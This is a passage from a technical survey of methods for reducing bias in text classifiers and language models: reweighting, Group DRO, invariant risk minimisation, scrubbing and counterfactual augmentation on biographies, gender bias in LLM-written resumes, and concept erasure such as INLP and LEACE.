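The comparison of authors uses a separate set of tweets from people who had stated their race in a survey. These tweets had no toxicity labels, so the ratio measures bias only if both groups write toxic tweets equally often. AFLite lowered the ratio, but no more than discarding two-thirds of the data at random did. Training on hard examples reduced false alarms on the dialect but left the largest ratio of the five.

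Neutral words such as "gay" and "Muslim" were more strongly linked to toxicity in the easy examples than in the full data. Yet the classifier trained on the easy examples wrongly flagged only 5.9% of harmless tweets containing such words, compared with 10.2% for the original classifier. Only 602 test tweets contained these words, so a few tweets could change the percentages noticeably. Even so, a weaker correlation in the data was a poor guide to which classifier would behave better.

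Relabelling did best on both the dialect test and the comparison of authors. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-3 to rewrite tweets labelled toxic from African American English into the English more typical of white users. If a classifier judged the rewritten tweet harmless, they changed the original's label to harmless, which they did for 954 of 8,260 tweets. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% on average. Zhou and colleagues warn against using the method in practice, partly because GPT-3 had probably seen little African American English and can itself produce toxic text. Their experiment suggests that the filters achieved so little because filtering removes examples without correcting labels. If annotators have mislabelled a dialect throughout the dataset, many of the labels that remain will be wrong.

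### Weighting thousands of words at once

Dropping an example gives it a weight of zero, and adding a copy doubles its weight. Reweighting allows any value in between and needs no new text. Serrano and colleagues used it to balance thousands of words at once.

Let qᵢ be the weight of example i, where no weight is negative and all the weights add up to 1. For a word j and a label y, the weighted share of the word's appearances that carry the label is

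q(y | j) = (total weight of examples with word j and label y) / (total weight of examples with word j)

In a dataset with K labels, the goal is for this share to equal 1/K for every word and label. A program searches for the weights that minimise

Σ (q(y | j) − 1/K)²

where the sum covers all words and labels. During training, the error on example i then counts n·qᵢ times, where n is the number of examples, so the average example still counts once.

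On SNLI, the program balanced 3,866 words, nearly all those that appeared in at least 100 of the 549,367 examples. The researchers also applied it to MNLI, QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) and QQP (whether two questions mean the same thing). They measured imbalance as the average distance between a label's share and the balanced share, and did the same for 200 random pairs of adjacent words, which the program was not set to balance.

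| Dataset | Words, before | Words, after | Word pairs, before | Word pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| MNLI | 0.022 | 0.084 | – | – |
| QNLI | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| QQP | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |

A value of 0.057 means a label's share was typically 5.7 percentage points away from an even split. On MNLI the imbalance nearly quadrupled, and Serrano and colleagues left that dataset out of the later experiments. They suggest it started with too little bias to reduce further with ease. But equal weights were always an available solution and would have kept the imbalance at 0.022, so the increase reflects the program or its squared-error goal, not a limit of the data.

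### Comparing usual and unusual labels

To test whether the trained models were still biased, Serrano and colleagues chose the 50 words most strongly linked to each label, leaving out very common words such as "the". They divided the test examples containing these words into a "usual" set, where the example has the label linked to the word, such as a contradiction containing "nobody", and an "unusual" set of exceptions. An example that contains several of the words can belong to both sets. A model that has learned these links should be more accurate on the usual set.

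The permutation test calculates how likely such a difference would be by chance, a probability called the p-value. Suppose a model is tested on six usual and four unusual examples and gets seven right, including all six usual ones. There are 120 ways to choose which seven of the ten are right, and only four include all six usual examples. If the model were equally good at both kinds, the probability of a result this lopsided would therefore be 4/120, or about 3%.

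The researchers trained RoBERTa three times on each version of each dataset. Reweighting raised the highest p-value from about 10⁻²³ to 10⁻¹⁴ on SNLI and from about 10⁻¹⁷ to 10⁻⁵ on QQP, so there was still very strong evidence of bias in both. On QNLI, the p-values ranged from 0.006 to 0.05 before reweighting, which is mixed evidence of bias, and from 0.26 to 0.76 afterwards, which is no significant evidence.

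RoBERTa might have learned some of these links from its pretraining text, so Serrano and colleagues also trained smaller networks from scratch. All of them were biased, even on the reweighted data. On QNLI the p-value was about 10⁻¹⁰ after reweighting, and on QQP the evidence of bias became stronger. Pretraining therefore can't explain all the remaining bias.

### Why balanced words can leave unbalanced pairs

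Balancing every word doesn't balance the combinations, as the phrases "very good" and "not bad" showed. Take four texts with the same pattern:

| The text contains | Label |
|---|---|
| Both A and B | Positive |
| Neither | Positive |
| Only A | Negative |
| Only B | Negative |

Each word is already balanced on its own, but every text that contains both is positive. No set of weights can balance the pair, because the data contains no negative text with both words.

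Reweighting can also strengthen misleading links between phrases and labels. In SNLI, the word "nobody" appears in 2,368 contradictions and 13 other examples. To give each of the three labels a third of the weight, the 13 exceptions must carry two-thirds of it, which makes each exception about 364 times as heavy as a contradiction. Any other phrase in those 13 examples gets the same extra weight. A phrase that appears in one of them and in a few dozen ordinary examples will then seem to belong almost entirely with the exception's label. The actual weights will differ because the program balances thousands of words together, but they are pushed in the same direction. *CoBA* similarly warns that reweighting can overemphasise irrelevant features.

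Serrano and colleagues suggest that the biased pairs may have led the models back to the biased words. They also offer a simpler explanation, that extra weight doesn't add variety. A model trained on 13 heavily weighted exceptions still has only 13 to learn from, and may not learn what exceptions look like in general.

### How much the study proves

Serrano and colleagues conclude that changing the distribution of existing training data may not be enough to reduce bias in models, but their results support a narrower claim.

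A tiny p-value, like a large z, is strong evidence of a difference but not necessarily of a large one. If a model is 92% accurate on usual examples and 90% on unusual ones, the p-value is about 0.24 with 200 examples in each set and about 0.0000004 with 10,000. The tiny p-values on SNLI and QQP could therefore come from a modest difference in accuracy, and the study doesn't report how large the difference was.

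The p-values give a rough idea of how much the difference shrank, because the test examples stayed the same and overall accuracy changed by only about a point. Converting them back into standard deviations suggests that the difference fell by about 30% on SNLI and 35% on QQP, averaged over the three runs. The runs varied widely, and one on QQP had a p-value within the original range. Reweighting seems to have reduced the difference but left most of it in place.

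A difference in accuracy may also have causes other than bias. Serrano and colleagues give the example of "favorite" in SNLI, which mostly appears in neutral hypotheses because a photo caption rarely reveals what someone likes best. The few exceptions may be badly written or mislabelled. They use this to explain why models learn little from such examples, but the test set may have the same problem, and even an unbiased model would do worse on unusual test examples if more of them were faulty.

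Finally, the study tried only one, demanding way of choosing weights. Methods that balance a small number of known groups have done better. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares several of them on CivilComments and MNLI. A group here is a combination of a label and an attribute, such as harmless comments that mention a particular religion. Resampling draws examples from small groups more often, which has much the same effect as giving them more weight.

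| Method | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst group | MNLI, average | MNLI, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.4% | 63.7% | 80.9% | 66.8% |
| Resampling | 82.2% | 73.3% | 77.2% | 72.3% |
| Group DRO | 81.8% | 70.6% | 81.1% | 76.0% |
| SCER | 81.7% | 74.0% | 80.4% | 76.8% |

Resampling raised accuracy on the worst group in CivilComments by almost ten points without changing the model or how it learns. Changes to the data can therefore help a great deal when a developer knows which groups to balance, but the worst group's accuracy was still about nine points below the average.

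### Training for the worst-off group

Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, keeps the data as it is and changes the goal of training. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all examples, so a model can neglect a small group at little cost. Group DRO minimises the error of whichever group is currently doing worst:

minimise over models f: max over groups g of (average error of f on group g)

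Group DRO shifts the weights towards groups with high error during training, whereas resampling fixes them in advance. Neither method is clearly better in the table, as resampling did better on CivilComments and Group DRO did better on MNLI.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains why Group DRO can fail. Group DRO ensures low error on the training examples of small groups, but this doesn't guarantee high accuracy on new examples from those groups. A large model can memorise a few dozen exceptions and still follow the accidental link everywhere else. The same problem probably limits reweighting, since a memorised example produces almost no error, and giving it a large weight changes little.

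SCER, which Park and colleagues propose, averages the model's internal representations for each group to find the direction that separates groups with the same label but different attributes. It then penalises the classifier for using that direction. On CivilComments, its lead over resampling is within the variation between runs. The advantage was clearer in a test on images of coloured digits, where one group was missing from the training data. SCER reached 59.6% on the worst group, compared with 44.1% for Group DRO and 16.3% for resampling, which can't draw more examples from an empty group.

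All of these methods need to know which group each example belongs to. *Robust Debias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) replaces fixed groups with hidden ones, which a small network assigns, giving extra weight to types of bias that are rare in the data. It then trains the language model on the largest errors within each group. The paper applied this method to models of the BERT family, which were trained to fill in missing words in about 157,000 template sentences about gender, race and religion. On the StereoSet test, a model with no preference between stereotypes and their opposites scores 50. BERT scored 59.2 after ordinary training on these sentences and 52.3 with the new method. When other topics made up most of the training sentences, the scores were 63.9 and 56.5.

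These scores come from stereotype tests rather than decisions about people, and the models are small by current standards. The method also weights sentences by topic, such as gender or religion, without separating sentences about women from sentences about men, so it isn't obvious why lower errors should lead to more equal treatment.

### Using links that change between datasets

Another approach relies on the fact that accidental links often vary in strength from one source of data to another, while the real signal stays the same. Invariant risk minimisation divides the training data into "environments" and penalises a model for using anything whose relationship to the label changes between them. In its usual form, the model Φ minimises

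Σ over environments e: [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ]

Here Rₑ is the average error in environment e, w is a number that scales the model's outputs, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The slope is zero when making the model more or less confident would not reduce its error in that environment. Suppose gender matches the stereotype for an occupation 99% of the time in one environment and 80% in another. A model that relies on gender should be very confident in the first and less confident in the second. No single level of confidence suits both, so the penalty is above zero.

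Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested this with the biography dataset from De-Arteaga and colleagues. They built ten tasks, each with one typically male and one typically female occupation, and used the 99% and 80% environments for training. They reversed the link completely in the test data, so that every nurse, for instance, was a man. They also made a quarter of the training labels wrong, which made a model more likely to rely on gender. Average accuracy was 43.4% with ordinary training and 78.8% with the invariant method. Gains were larger for occupations that resemble each other, such as physician and nurse, where accuracy rose from 35.0% to 83.6%. For attorney and paralegal it rose from 8.4% to 47.1%, still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

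The method reduces accuracy when the accidental link still holds. In nine experiments with artificial links, accuracy on data like the training data fell by 2.2 to 11.7 points. Names that the model already associated with other things were also harder to correct for. In one test, film reviews mentioned Morgan Freeman when they were positive and Adam Sandler when they were negative. A strong penalty reduced the average drop in accuracy caused by a misleading name from 18.6 points to 4.9, but accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 75.9% to 71.6%.

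Grunenwald and colleagues trained only a final layer on top of a fixed language model, and they note that the method may behave differently when the whole model is trained. They also set the strength of the link in each environment themselves. In 2021, Dranker and colleagues found little benefit when they treated the natural genres of MNLI as environments, but the method did better when they built environments that differed in a known bias.

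## Removing or swapping references to gender and other attributes

When the training text is about people, a developer can also edit the references to a protected attribute. Scrubbing is meant to hide the attribute from the model by deleting words that directly indicate it, such as first names, pronouns and titles. Counterfactual augmentation keeps those words and adds copies of the text with the attribute switched, so that "she" and "he" appear equally often with every label. The attribute should then be no help in predicting the label.

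### One biography, edited both ways

Suppose a system has to infer people's occupations from their biographies, and one biography describes an invented surgeon, Anna Keller. The table shows her biography after scrubbing, which removes the words on the list De-Arteaga and colleagues used (the person's first name, the forms of "he" and "she", and "Mr", "Mrs" and "Ms"), and after swapping the genders word by word.

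| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Ms Anna Keller graduated from Wellesley College in 1998. She gave birth to a son during her training. Her husband, Mark, is a teacher. |
| Scrubbed | Keller graduated from Wellesley College in 1998. gave birth to a son during training. husband, Mark, is a teacher. |
| Swapped | Mr Anna Keller graduated from Wellesley College in 1998. He gave birth to a daughter during his training. His wife, Mark, is a teacher. |

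The broken grammar of the scrubbed version hardly affects a classifier that uses only which words occur. But readers can still tell that Keller is a woman, because she gave birth, has a husband and went to a women's college. Her graduation date also suggests she is about 50, so a developer who wanted to hide her age would have to delete the date too.

Swapping instead leaves names that don't match the pronouns, and it changes the child's gender for no reason. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Gaut and colleagues, 2019) describes a remedy called name anonymisation, which replaces every named entity with a code such as "E1". If the program treats colleges as named entities, this also removes Wellesley, which is both a clue to Keller's gender and a fact about her education.

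Blindly swapping gendered words creates nonsense such as "he gave birth", an example from Sun and colleagues, and anonymisation does not fix this. A developer could leave such sentences out of the swapped copies, but "gave birth" would then appear only in texts about women and would still reveal their gender.

Even swapping gendered words from a simple list requires some grammar. English "her" becomes "his" in "her training" but "him" in "the hospital hired her". Swapping is harder in languages with grammatical gender. To make the French sentence "Elle est née à Lyon et a commencé sa carrière en 1998" ("She was born in Lyon and began her career in 1998") describe a man, a program must change "elle" to "il" and "née" to "né" but keep "sa", which agrees with "carrière" rather than with the person. Changing "sa" to "son" would introduce a grammatical error, and deleting only "elle" would leave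 the gender visible in "née".

Most gendered words have an obvious counterpart. Swapping references to religion or ethnicity is harder because full augmentation needs a copy of the text for each of many groups, and many terms have no exact equivalent in another religion or culture.

### What the added copies change

Sun and colleagues report that, in early tests, augmentation helped systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to. Such a system may link "he" to a doctor more accurately than "she". Augmentation significantly reduced the difference in performance between sentences that fit such stereotypes and sentences that contradict them. In hate-speech detection, it greatly reduced the differences in error rates between male and female versions of the same text. However, augmentation doubles the size of the training set and requires a word list that people usually have to compile by hand.

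The copies can also create new correlations. Suppose 200 biographies contain the word "award" and half of them are about surgeons. Of the 100 that contain gendered words, 80 are about surgeons, compared with 20 of the 100 that don't. If a program copies only the texts with gendered words, "award" will appear in 300 texts, and 160 + 20 = 180 of them, or 60%, will be about surgeons. Giving each original and its copy half the normal weight would restore the balance.

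Joshi and He (2022), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found a similar side effect with another kind of augmentation, in which people edit a text just enough to change its correct label. This helped models learn the features the editors changed, but it could keep them from learning other useful features and could strengthen existing spurious correlations. For example, if editors always create a contradiction by inserting "not", negation becomes an even better predictor of contradiction. Joshi and He blame a lack of variety in the edits, which suggests that augmentation works better when editors change many features.

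A gender swap keeps the label, so their result doesn't carry over directly. But it changes only the words on the swap list. Suppose the word "caring" is common in biographies of nurses and in biographies of women. Once the swapped copies are added, "caring" appears with "he" as often as with "she", but its link to nursing is as strong as before. The classifier may still label a female surgeon a nurse if her biography contains "caring". Augmentation therefore helps most when a model relies on pronouns and other words on the swap list, and much less when it relies on proxies such as "caring".

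Swapping gender references also requires a label that would stay correct if the person's gender changed. Occupation labels usually would, but a label that marks insults against women would not. Developers apply the same principle to preference data by training reward models on pairs of answers that differ in a single feature.

### Biographies after scrubbing

De-Arteaga and colleagues tested scrubbing on Bias in Bios, a dataset they built from Common Crawl pages collected between 2014 and 2018. They looked for lines that began with a name followed by "is a" and a job title, and found 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. They took each person's occupation from the opening sentence, and a classifier then had to infer it from the rest of the biography. They took gender from the pronouns, so the dataset covers only men and women.

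The researchers trained three kinds of classifier: one that records which words occur, one that averages numerical representations of the words, and a small neural network that processes the words in order. Before scrubbing, the word-occurrence classifier correctly identified 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons, an equal-opportunity gap of 16.5 percentage points. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but 11.6% of those it correctly identified.

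Repeated use makes such an imbalance worse. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated a process in which the people recognised in one round become the candidates for the next, and the minority's share kept falling. If the two rates for surgeons stayed the same, women would make up about 9.2% of those recognised after a second round.

To isolate the effect of the gendered words, the researchers removed first names from the test biographies and switched the pronouns and titles. The predicted occupation changed for 5.5% of biographies with the word-occurrence classifier, 12.2% with the averaging classifier and 4.6% with the neural network. For example, the word-occurrence classifier identified some female rappers correctly only when their biographies used male pronouns. It had originally classified 14.7% of these rappers as models. The test has a small flaw, because "husband" was not on the list of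 words to switch. "Her husband" therefore became "his husband", which changes the implied sexual orientation as well as the gender.

Scrubbing left overall accuracy about the same, but the remaining gaps were very large for some occupations, and women were still at a disadvantage mainly in occupations where they were scarce. The correlation between the gap and the share of women in an occupation fell from 0.85 to 0.74 for the word-occurrence classifier, from 0.86 to 0.71 for the averaging classifier and from 0.82 to 0.74 for the neural network. The correlation measures how closely the gaps follow the share of women, not how large they are, so the gaps could have shrunk a lot even though the correlation fell only modestly.

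Perfect scrubbing would make it impossible to guess a person's gender better than by chance. To check this, De-Arteaga and colleagues took 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of 21 occupations, so that gender could not be predicted from occupation, and trained new classifiers to predict gender from the scrubbed text. The word-occurrence classifier was right 65.5% of the time and the neural network 68.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

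The neural network weighted the words "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female" most heavily in this task. All five refer to gender directly, so a longer deletion list would remove some of the remaining signal, but not all of it. De-Arteaga and colleagues plotted every word in the vocabulary by its correlation with gender and concluded that deleting all the correlated words would not be feasible.

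The occupation classifier also seemed to rely more on these words after explicit references to gender were removed. In every occupation, a network trained on scrubbed biographies gave "women" more weight than one trained on the originals. Such weights are indirect evidence, since a heavily weighted word doesn't always change the prediction. The weights were also above zero in occupations where the classifier showed little or no gap between men and women, so a model can use information about gender without treating them differently.

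Scrubbing only the training data can make a system rely more on gendered words. When De-Arteaga and colleagues gave unscrubbed biographies to a network trained on scrubbed ones, it put much more weight on "she" than a network trained on unscrubbed biographies did, although the word never appeared in the biographies it was trained on. Its numerical representations of words came from earlier training on other text, in which "she" was common. A developer who scrubs the training data therefore also has to scrub the texts the system processes in use.

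### Resumes that language models write

The clues left in human biographies may reflect either real differences, such as men and women choosing different specialities, or different habits of self-description. Researchers can rule out the first explanation by inventing the candidates and assigning their gender at random. A team at Bocconi University did this in *Automating inequality?*, published in PNAS in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), six language models wrote 35,280 resumes for 98 occupations, 60 for each combination of model and occupation. Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, lists the models as Llama 3.3 70B, Grok 4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, Mistral Large 3, GPT 5.4 and DeepSeek 3.2.

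The team then removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender and trained a classifier to predict which gender the model had been given. It was right 81% of the time. Accuracy on scrubbed human biographies was lower, at 65% to 68%, but the texts and classifiers differ too much for a fair comparison. Gender still showed in the wording, with resumes for women more often stressing friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which rarely lead to promotion.

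Models can also invent facts that fit a stereotype. Stanford University (2025) describes a study in *Nature* in which ChatGPT wrote resumes for hypothetical men and women and made the women younger and less experienced. Deleting pronouns from such a resume would leave invented dates, such as a graduation year, that would still be proxies for gender.

When developers have a language model rewrite biographies in neutral language, the model may replace an explicit reference to gender with a subtler one. The PNAS study tested three possible safeguards. When the models received detailed information about a candidate's education and experience, the resumes for men and women differed less, but the scores were still biased. Asking for gender neutrality changed almost nothing. Asking the models to favour women overcorrected badly, since it raised women's scores by more than 20%, according to SMC España's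 *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026).

The models also scored the resumes. The average gap between men and women was close to zero, but the gap varied by occupation. Female candidates scored about 2.7% lower than male ones in occupations where women hold at most 10% of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount where women hold more than 80%. Sun and colleagues had warned of this problem in 2019, using a hypothetical system that correctly links women to "secretary" 60% of the time and men 20% of the time, with the rates reversed for "doctor". Its average accuracy is the same for both genders, even though it is biased in both occupations.

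Other experiments found a similar pattern. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) had a language model score more than 14,000 artificial CVs modelled on the Mexican labour market, switching only the name and stated gender. Women's CVs scored higher when presented as men's for jobs such as truck driving, and men's CVs scored higher when presented as women's for nursing and primary teaching. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) asked several open models whether a man or an equally qualified woman should get an interview for each of 332,044 real job postings. Women did worse in male-dominated occupations and better in female-associated ones, but these effects didn't always cancel out, and most of the models favoured men overall.

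A 2.7% difference in scores is small, but it can change who passes a screening. In the PNAS team's simulation of hiring, women in the most male-dominated occupations were 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass the first screening. If scores follow a bell curve and about half of the candidates pass, a shift of only 0.12 standard deviations would produce that gap, because many candidates score close to the cut-off. The same shift across thousands of applications could affect many people, although the study didn't follow any real hiring decisions.

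The most useful finding for scrubbing is that the bias had two sources. The models scored the same resume differently when the team changed only the stated gender, and the wording that models had generated for men and women also affected the scores. Deleting the stated gender addresses only the first source.

A name and an explicit statement of gender don't always have the same effect. When the gender was stated in one study, the six models recommended 1.6% less pay for women on average, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. When a name was the only sign of gender, five of the models still recommended less for women in occupations with a large pay gap, while GPT 5.4 tended to do the opposite. Developers therefore have to test each model to find out what removing names achieves.

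The experiments were in English and used the American labour market as their reference. Elass (2024), in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, registered the design in May 2024, before any of the six models existed. The public part of that plan lists gender differences in the resumes and in screening rates as the main outcomes, but doesn't include dividing occupations by their share of women. The registration therefore protects the overall comparison against selective reporting more than it protects the split by occupation. The split is more credible because two other papers, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi and also Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa, found it with different data.

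### Which proxies to remove

*When it comes to jobs, AI does not like parents*, an article in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, concludes that gender is almost impossible to hide in a CV because it affects how people write, where they work and what they study. A developer therefore has to decide which of these proxies for gender are worth removing.

The case for removal is strongest when a clue has no bearing on the job. In the PNAS experiment, a model called a woman friendly because of a randomly assigned gender, so deleting the word loses no information about her as a candidate. In Bias in Bios, too, removing names and pronouns barely affected the classifier's accuracy.

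A word such as "obstetrics" is different, because it may suggest that a doctor is a woman but also describes the work. One way to tell the two kinds of clue apart is to look at each gender separately and compare two probabilities:

P(occupation | word, gender) and P(occupation | gender)

Suppose 60% of the women in a dataset of nurses and physicians are nurses. If the share is also 60% among women whose biographies mention a husband, and mentioning one makes no difference to the share among men either, then "husband" helps predict occupation only by revealing gender. A developer can delete it without losing other information about occupation. If only 5% of the women whose biographies mention "obstetric surgery" are nurses, the phrase helps predict occupation even among women, and deleting it would make obstetric surgeons of both genders harder to recognise. This comparison is unreliable for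 rare words and can miss words that indicate occupation only in combination.

Sometimes a developer can keep the useful part of a detail and drop the rest. "Graduated from Wellesley College in 1998" could become "has a bachelor's degree", and a list of dated jobs could become a number of years of experience. These changes hide Keller's gender and age better than deleting her name does. They also remove the college's name, which in other cases can hint at race. But they hide the quality of the college and how recent the experience is, which some employers consider relevant.

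Removing too much detail creates another risk when a language model writes or rewrites the text. In the PNAS experiment, more facts about education and experience reduced the differences between men's and women's resumes. Bot Mutiny suggests that concrete information makes the model less likely to invent a generic profile. Removing everything that correlates with gender from a resume could therefore make the model more likely to invent one.

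Some tasks require the attribute. "I'm happy" becomes "je suis heureux" in French if the speaker is a man and "je suis heureuse" if she is a woman, and a translation system trained mostly on male speakers tends to choose the masculine. Sun and colleagues describe a method that adds a tag for the speaker's gender to the start of each sentence, which significantly improved English-to-French translation for female speakers. Even where the system should not see gender, the developer needs a separate record of it, because calculating an equal-opportunity gap requires knowing who belongs to which group.

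## Erasing an attribute from a model's representations

Scrubbing and swapping change the text a developer trains on, but a model can also carry bias from text the developer never edited, as De-Arteaga and colleagues found with the word "she". Developers who start from a pretrained model face the same problem. They can't clean the corpus it was trained on, but they can change the numbers it passes to a classifier.

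A language model represents a text as a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. BERT, for example, turns a biography into 768 numbers, from which a classifier can predict the person's occupation. Concept erasure changes such vectors so that a classifier can no longer predict a chosen attribute from them, ideally while keeping all other information. To check the result, the developer trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the attribute from the changed vectors. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cut-off. A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, can also use more complicated patterns, such as whether a number is unusually far from its average in either direction.

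### Removing one gender direction

Early work on erasure used word embeddings, which give each word its own vector. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues measured the gender bias of a word w by comparing its vector with the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she":

bias(w) = w · (he − she)

The dot stands for multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the products. A positive result means that the word leans towards "he". To neutralise a word, they subtracted the part of its vector that lies along a gender direction g of length 1, which they estimated from ten pairs of gendered words:

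w′ = w − (w · g) g

After this step, w′ · g is exactly zero. They also adjusted the vectors so that each neutral word was equally close to both words in each gendered pair. In 2018, Zhao and colleagues instead trained a new embedding, GN-GloVe, that concentrates gender information in the last number of each vector, so that users can drop that number.

Both methods did well on the measure of bias they were designed to reduce. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether the methods had removed the bias or only hidden it. They excluded words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother", and used the original embeddings to find the other words that were most strongly associated with either gender. Examples from the embedding that Bolukbasi and colleagues had debiased include "petite" and "sassy" for women and "burly" and "rookie" for men.

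For the clustering test, they took the 500 most female-leaning and 500 most male-leaning words and had an algorithm group nearby vectors into two clusters, without information about gender. They checked how well the clusters matched the words' original leanings. For the recovery test, they took 2,500 words of each kind, trained a nonlinear classifier to predict the original leaning from 1,000 of the 5,000 vectors, and tested it on the other 4,000. Guessing would be right half the time in either test.

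| Embedding | Clustering, before | Clustering, after | Recovery, before | Recovery, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolukbasi and colleagues | 99.9% | 92.5% | 98.25% | 88.88% |
| GN-GloVe | 100% | 85.6% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

The "before" figures for GN-GloVe come from an ordinary embedding trained on the same text.

Most of the gender information remained because removing one direction hardly changes which words are close to each other. Suppose each vector had only two numbers, one for gender and one for caring work, with "nurse" at (−0.6, 0.8), "caregiver" at (−0.5, 0.9) and "captain" at (0.5, −0.7). Setting the first number to zero leaves 0.8, 0.9 and −0.7. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "caregiver" and far from "captain".

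Gonen and Goldberg also counted how many of a word's nearest neighbours had originally leaned towards men. Across a list of professions, the correlation between this count and the profession's original bias fell only from 0.747 to 0.606 in the 2016 embedding, and from 0.820 to 0.792 in GN-GloVe. Male names were still significantly closer than female names to words about careers, and female names were closer to words about family. They warn that a resume classifier that never sees an explicit reference to gender could still learn from biased past decisions to favour other words typical of men.

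The neighbour count may overstate the problem, because words can be close for good reasons. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Null It Out* that "chemist" should be near other scientific words. If those words originally leaned towards men, "chemist" will count as male-leaning however well the debiasing worked. The same is partly true of the clusters, since "nurse" and "caregiver" belong together in any sensible embedding. But whatever the reason for the clusters, a classifier that learns to prefer one of them would disadvantage one gender.

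### Projecting until the probes fail

Ravfogel and colleagues argue that people can't pick all the relevant directions by intuition. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), finds the directions by training probes. The developer trains a linear probe to predict gender, which gives a list of weights w₁, and removes the direction of those weights from every vector by multiplying it by the matrix

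P₁ = I − w₁w₁ᵀ / (w₁ᵀw₁)

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The projected vectors lie in the probe's nullspace, the set of vectors to which its weights give a total of zero, so the probe is now useless. A new probe may still find gender in another direction, so the developer trains one on the projected vectors, removes its direction as well, and continues until new probes do no better than guessing. The complete eraser is the product of all the steps:

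P = Pₙ … P₂P₁

On word embeddings, 35 rounds of learning and removing gender directions reduced a linear probe's accuracy at predicting gender from 100% to 49.3%. After ten rounds the probe's accuracy was 54.4%, compared with 80.7% after removing ten directions that people had chosen from pairs such as "woman" and "man". But a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy after all 35 rounds. Another nonlinear classifier, of the type Gonen and Goldberg had used, did no better than chance on the same vectors, so one probe's failure is weak evidence that the information is gone.

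Ravfogel and colleagues also applied INLP to Bias in Bios, the dataset of biographies. They summarised the equal-opportunity gaps across occupations as a root mean square, which gives large gaps more influence. With BERT's vectors, this figure fell from 18.4 to 9.5 percentage points, while accuracy on occupations fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. For a classifier that adds up word vectors, the correlation between the gap and the share of women in an occupation fell from 0.90 to 0.43. Scrubbing names and pronouns had lowered it only to 0.71 for a similar classifier, whereas INLP left those words in the text.

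INLP reduces accuracy partly because it removes so much. The BERT experiment used 300 rounds, each of which can remove one of the 768 dimensions. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found that a single projection, along the difference between the groups' average vectors, hid gender from linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. It also changed the relationships between other words less than INLP did.

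### When no linear probe can succeed

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, explain why one projection can be enough. They prove that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if, and only if, every group has the same average vector:

E[x | z] = E[x] for every group z

This is equivalent to zero covariance between each number in the vector and membership of each group.

A linear probe's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average vector, so if the groups' average vectors are equal, their average scores are too. The usual training losses are convex, so replacing varied scores with their average can't increase the average loss. The probe therefore does at least as well by giving every vector the same score, which is a constant guess. Conversely, if the average vectors differ, a probe can always lower its loss by giving a little weight to the direction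 between them.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the vectors, measured by the average squared distance. With two groups, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − [ δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) ] δ

where μ is the overall average vector, δ is the difference between the two groups' averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary and how they vary together. The expression in square brackets is a single number that measures how far x leans towards one group. On average it is exactly 1 higher in one group than in the other, so subtracting that multiple of δ cancels the difference. The developer computes the formula once, without training any probes.

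LEACE removes at most one dimension for an attribute with two values. To erase part of speech, which had 18 values, it removed 17 dimensions from BERT's vectors. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, but probes could still predict part of speech better than chance.

The guarantee applies only to the data used to compute the averages. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a linear probe trained on those same data will perform at chance by construction, so the result does not show whether the erasure works on new data. To find out, a developer has to test the eraser on examples not used to fit it.

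### Gender within an occupation

On Bias in Bios, LEACE reduced the typical gap from 19.8 to 8.4 points, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when Belrose and colleagues refitted the occupation classifier to the erased vectors, the gap rose to 15.8 points and accuracy to 78.1%. The gap widened even though the refitted classifier was linear and no linear probe could find gender in the vectors as a whole.

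A likely explanation is that equal averages across the whole dataset don't imply equal averages within each occupation, which is where the equal-opportunity gap arises. Suppose 80% of the women and 20% of the men in a dataset are nurses, the rest are surgeons, and some linear score averages 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons, regardless of gender. The women average 0.8 and the men 0.2, so LEACE has to remove a difference of 0.6. It can give everyone the same score, which destroys information about occupation. Otherwise it has to lower the women's scores relative to the men's within each occupation, which makes gender predictable from the score among nurses and among surgeons.

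He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable for linear erasure whenever the attribute and the task are associated. If gender makes no difference to the average score within an occupation, then

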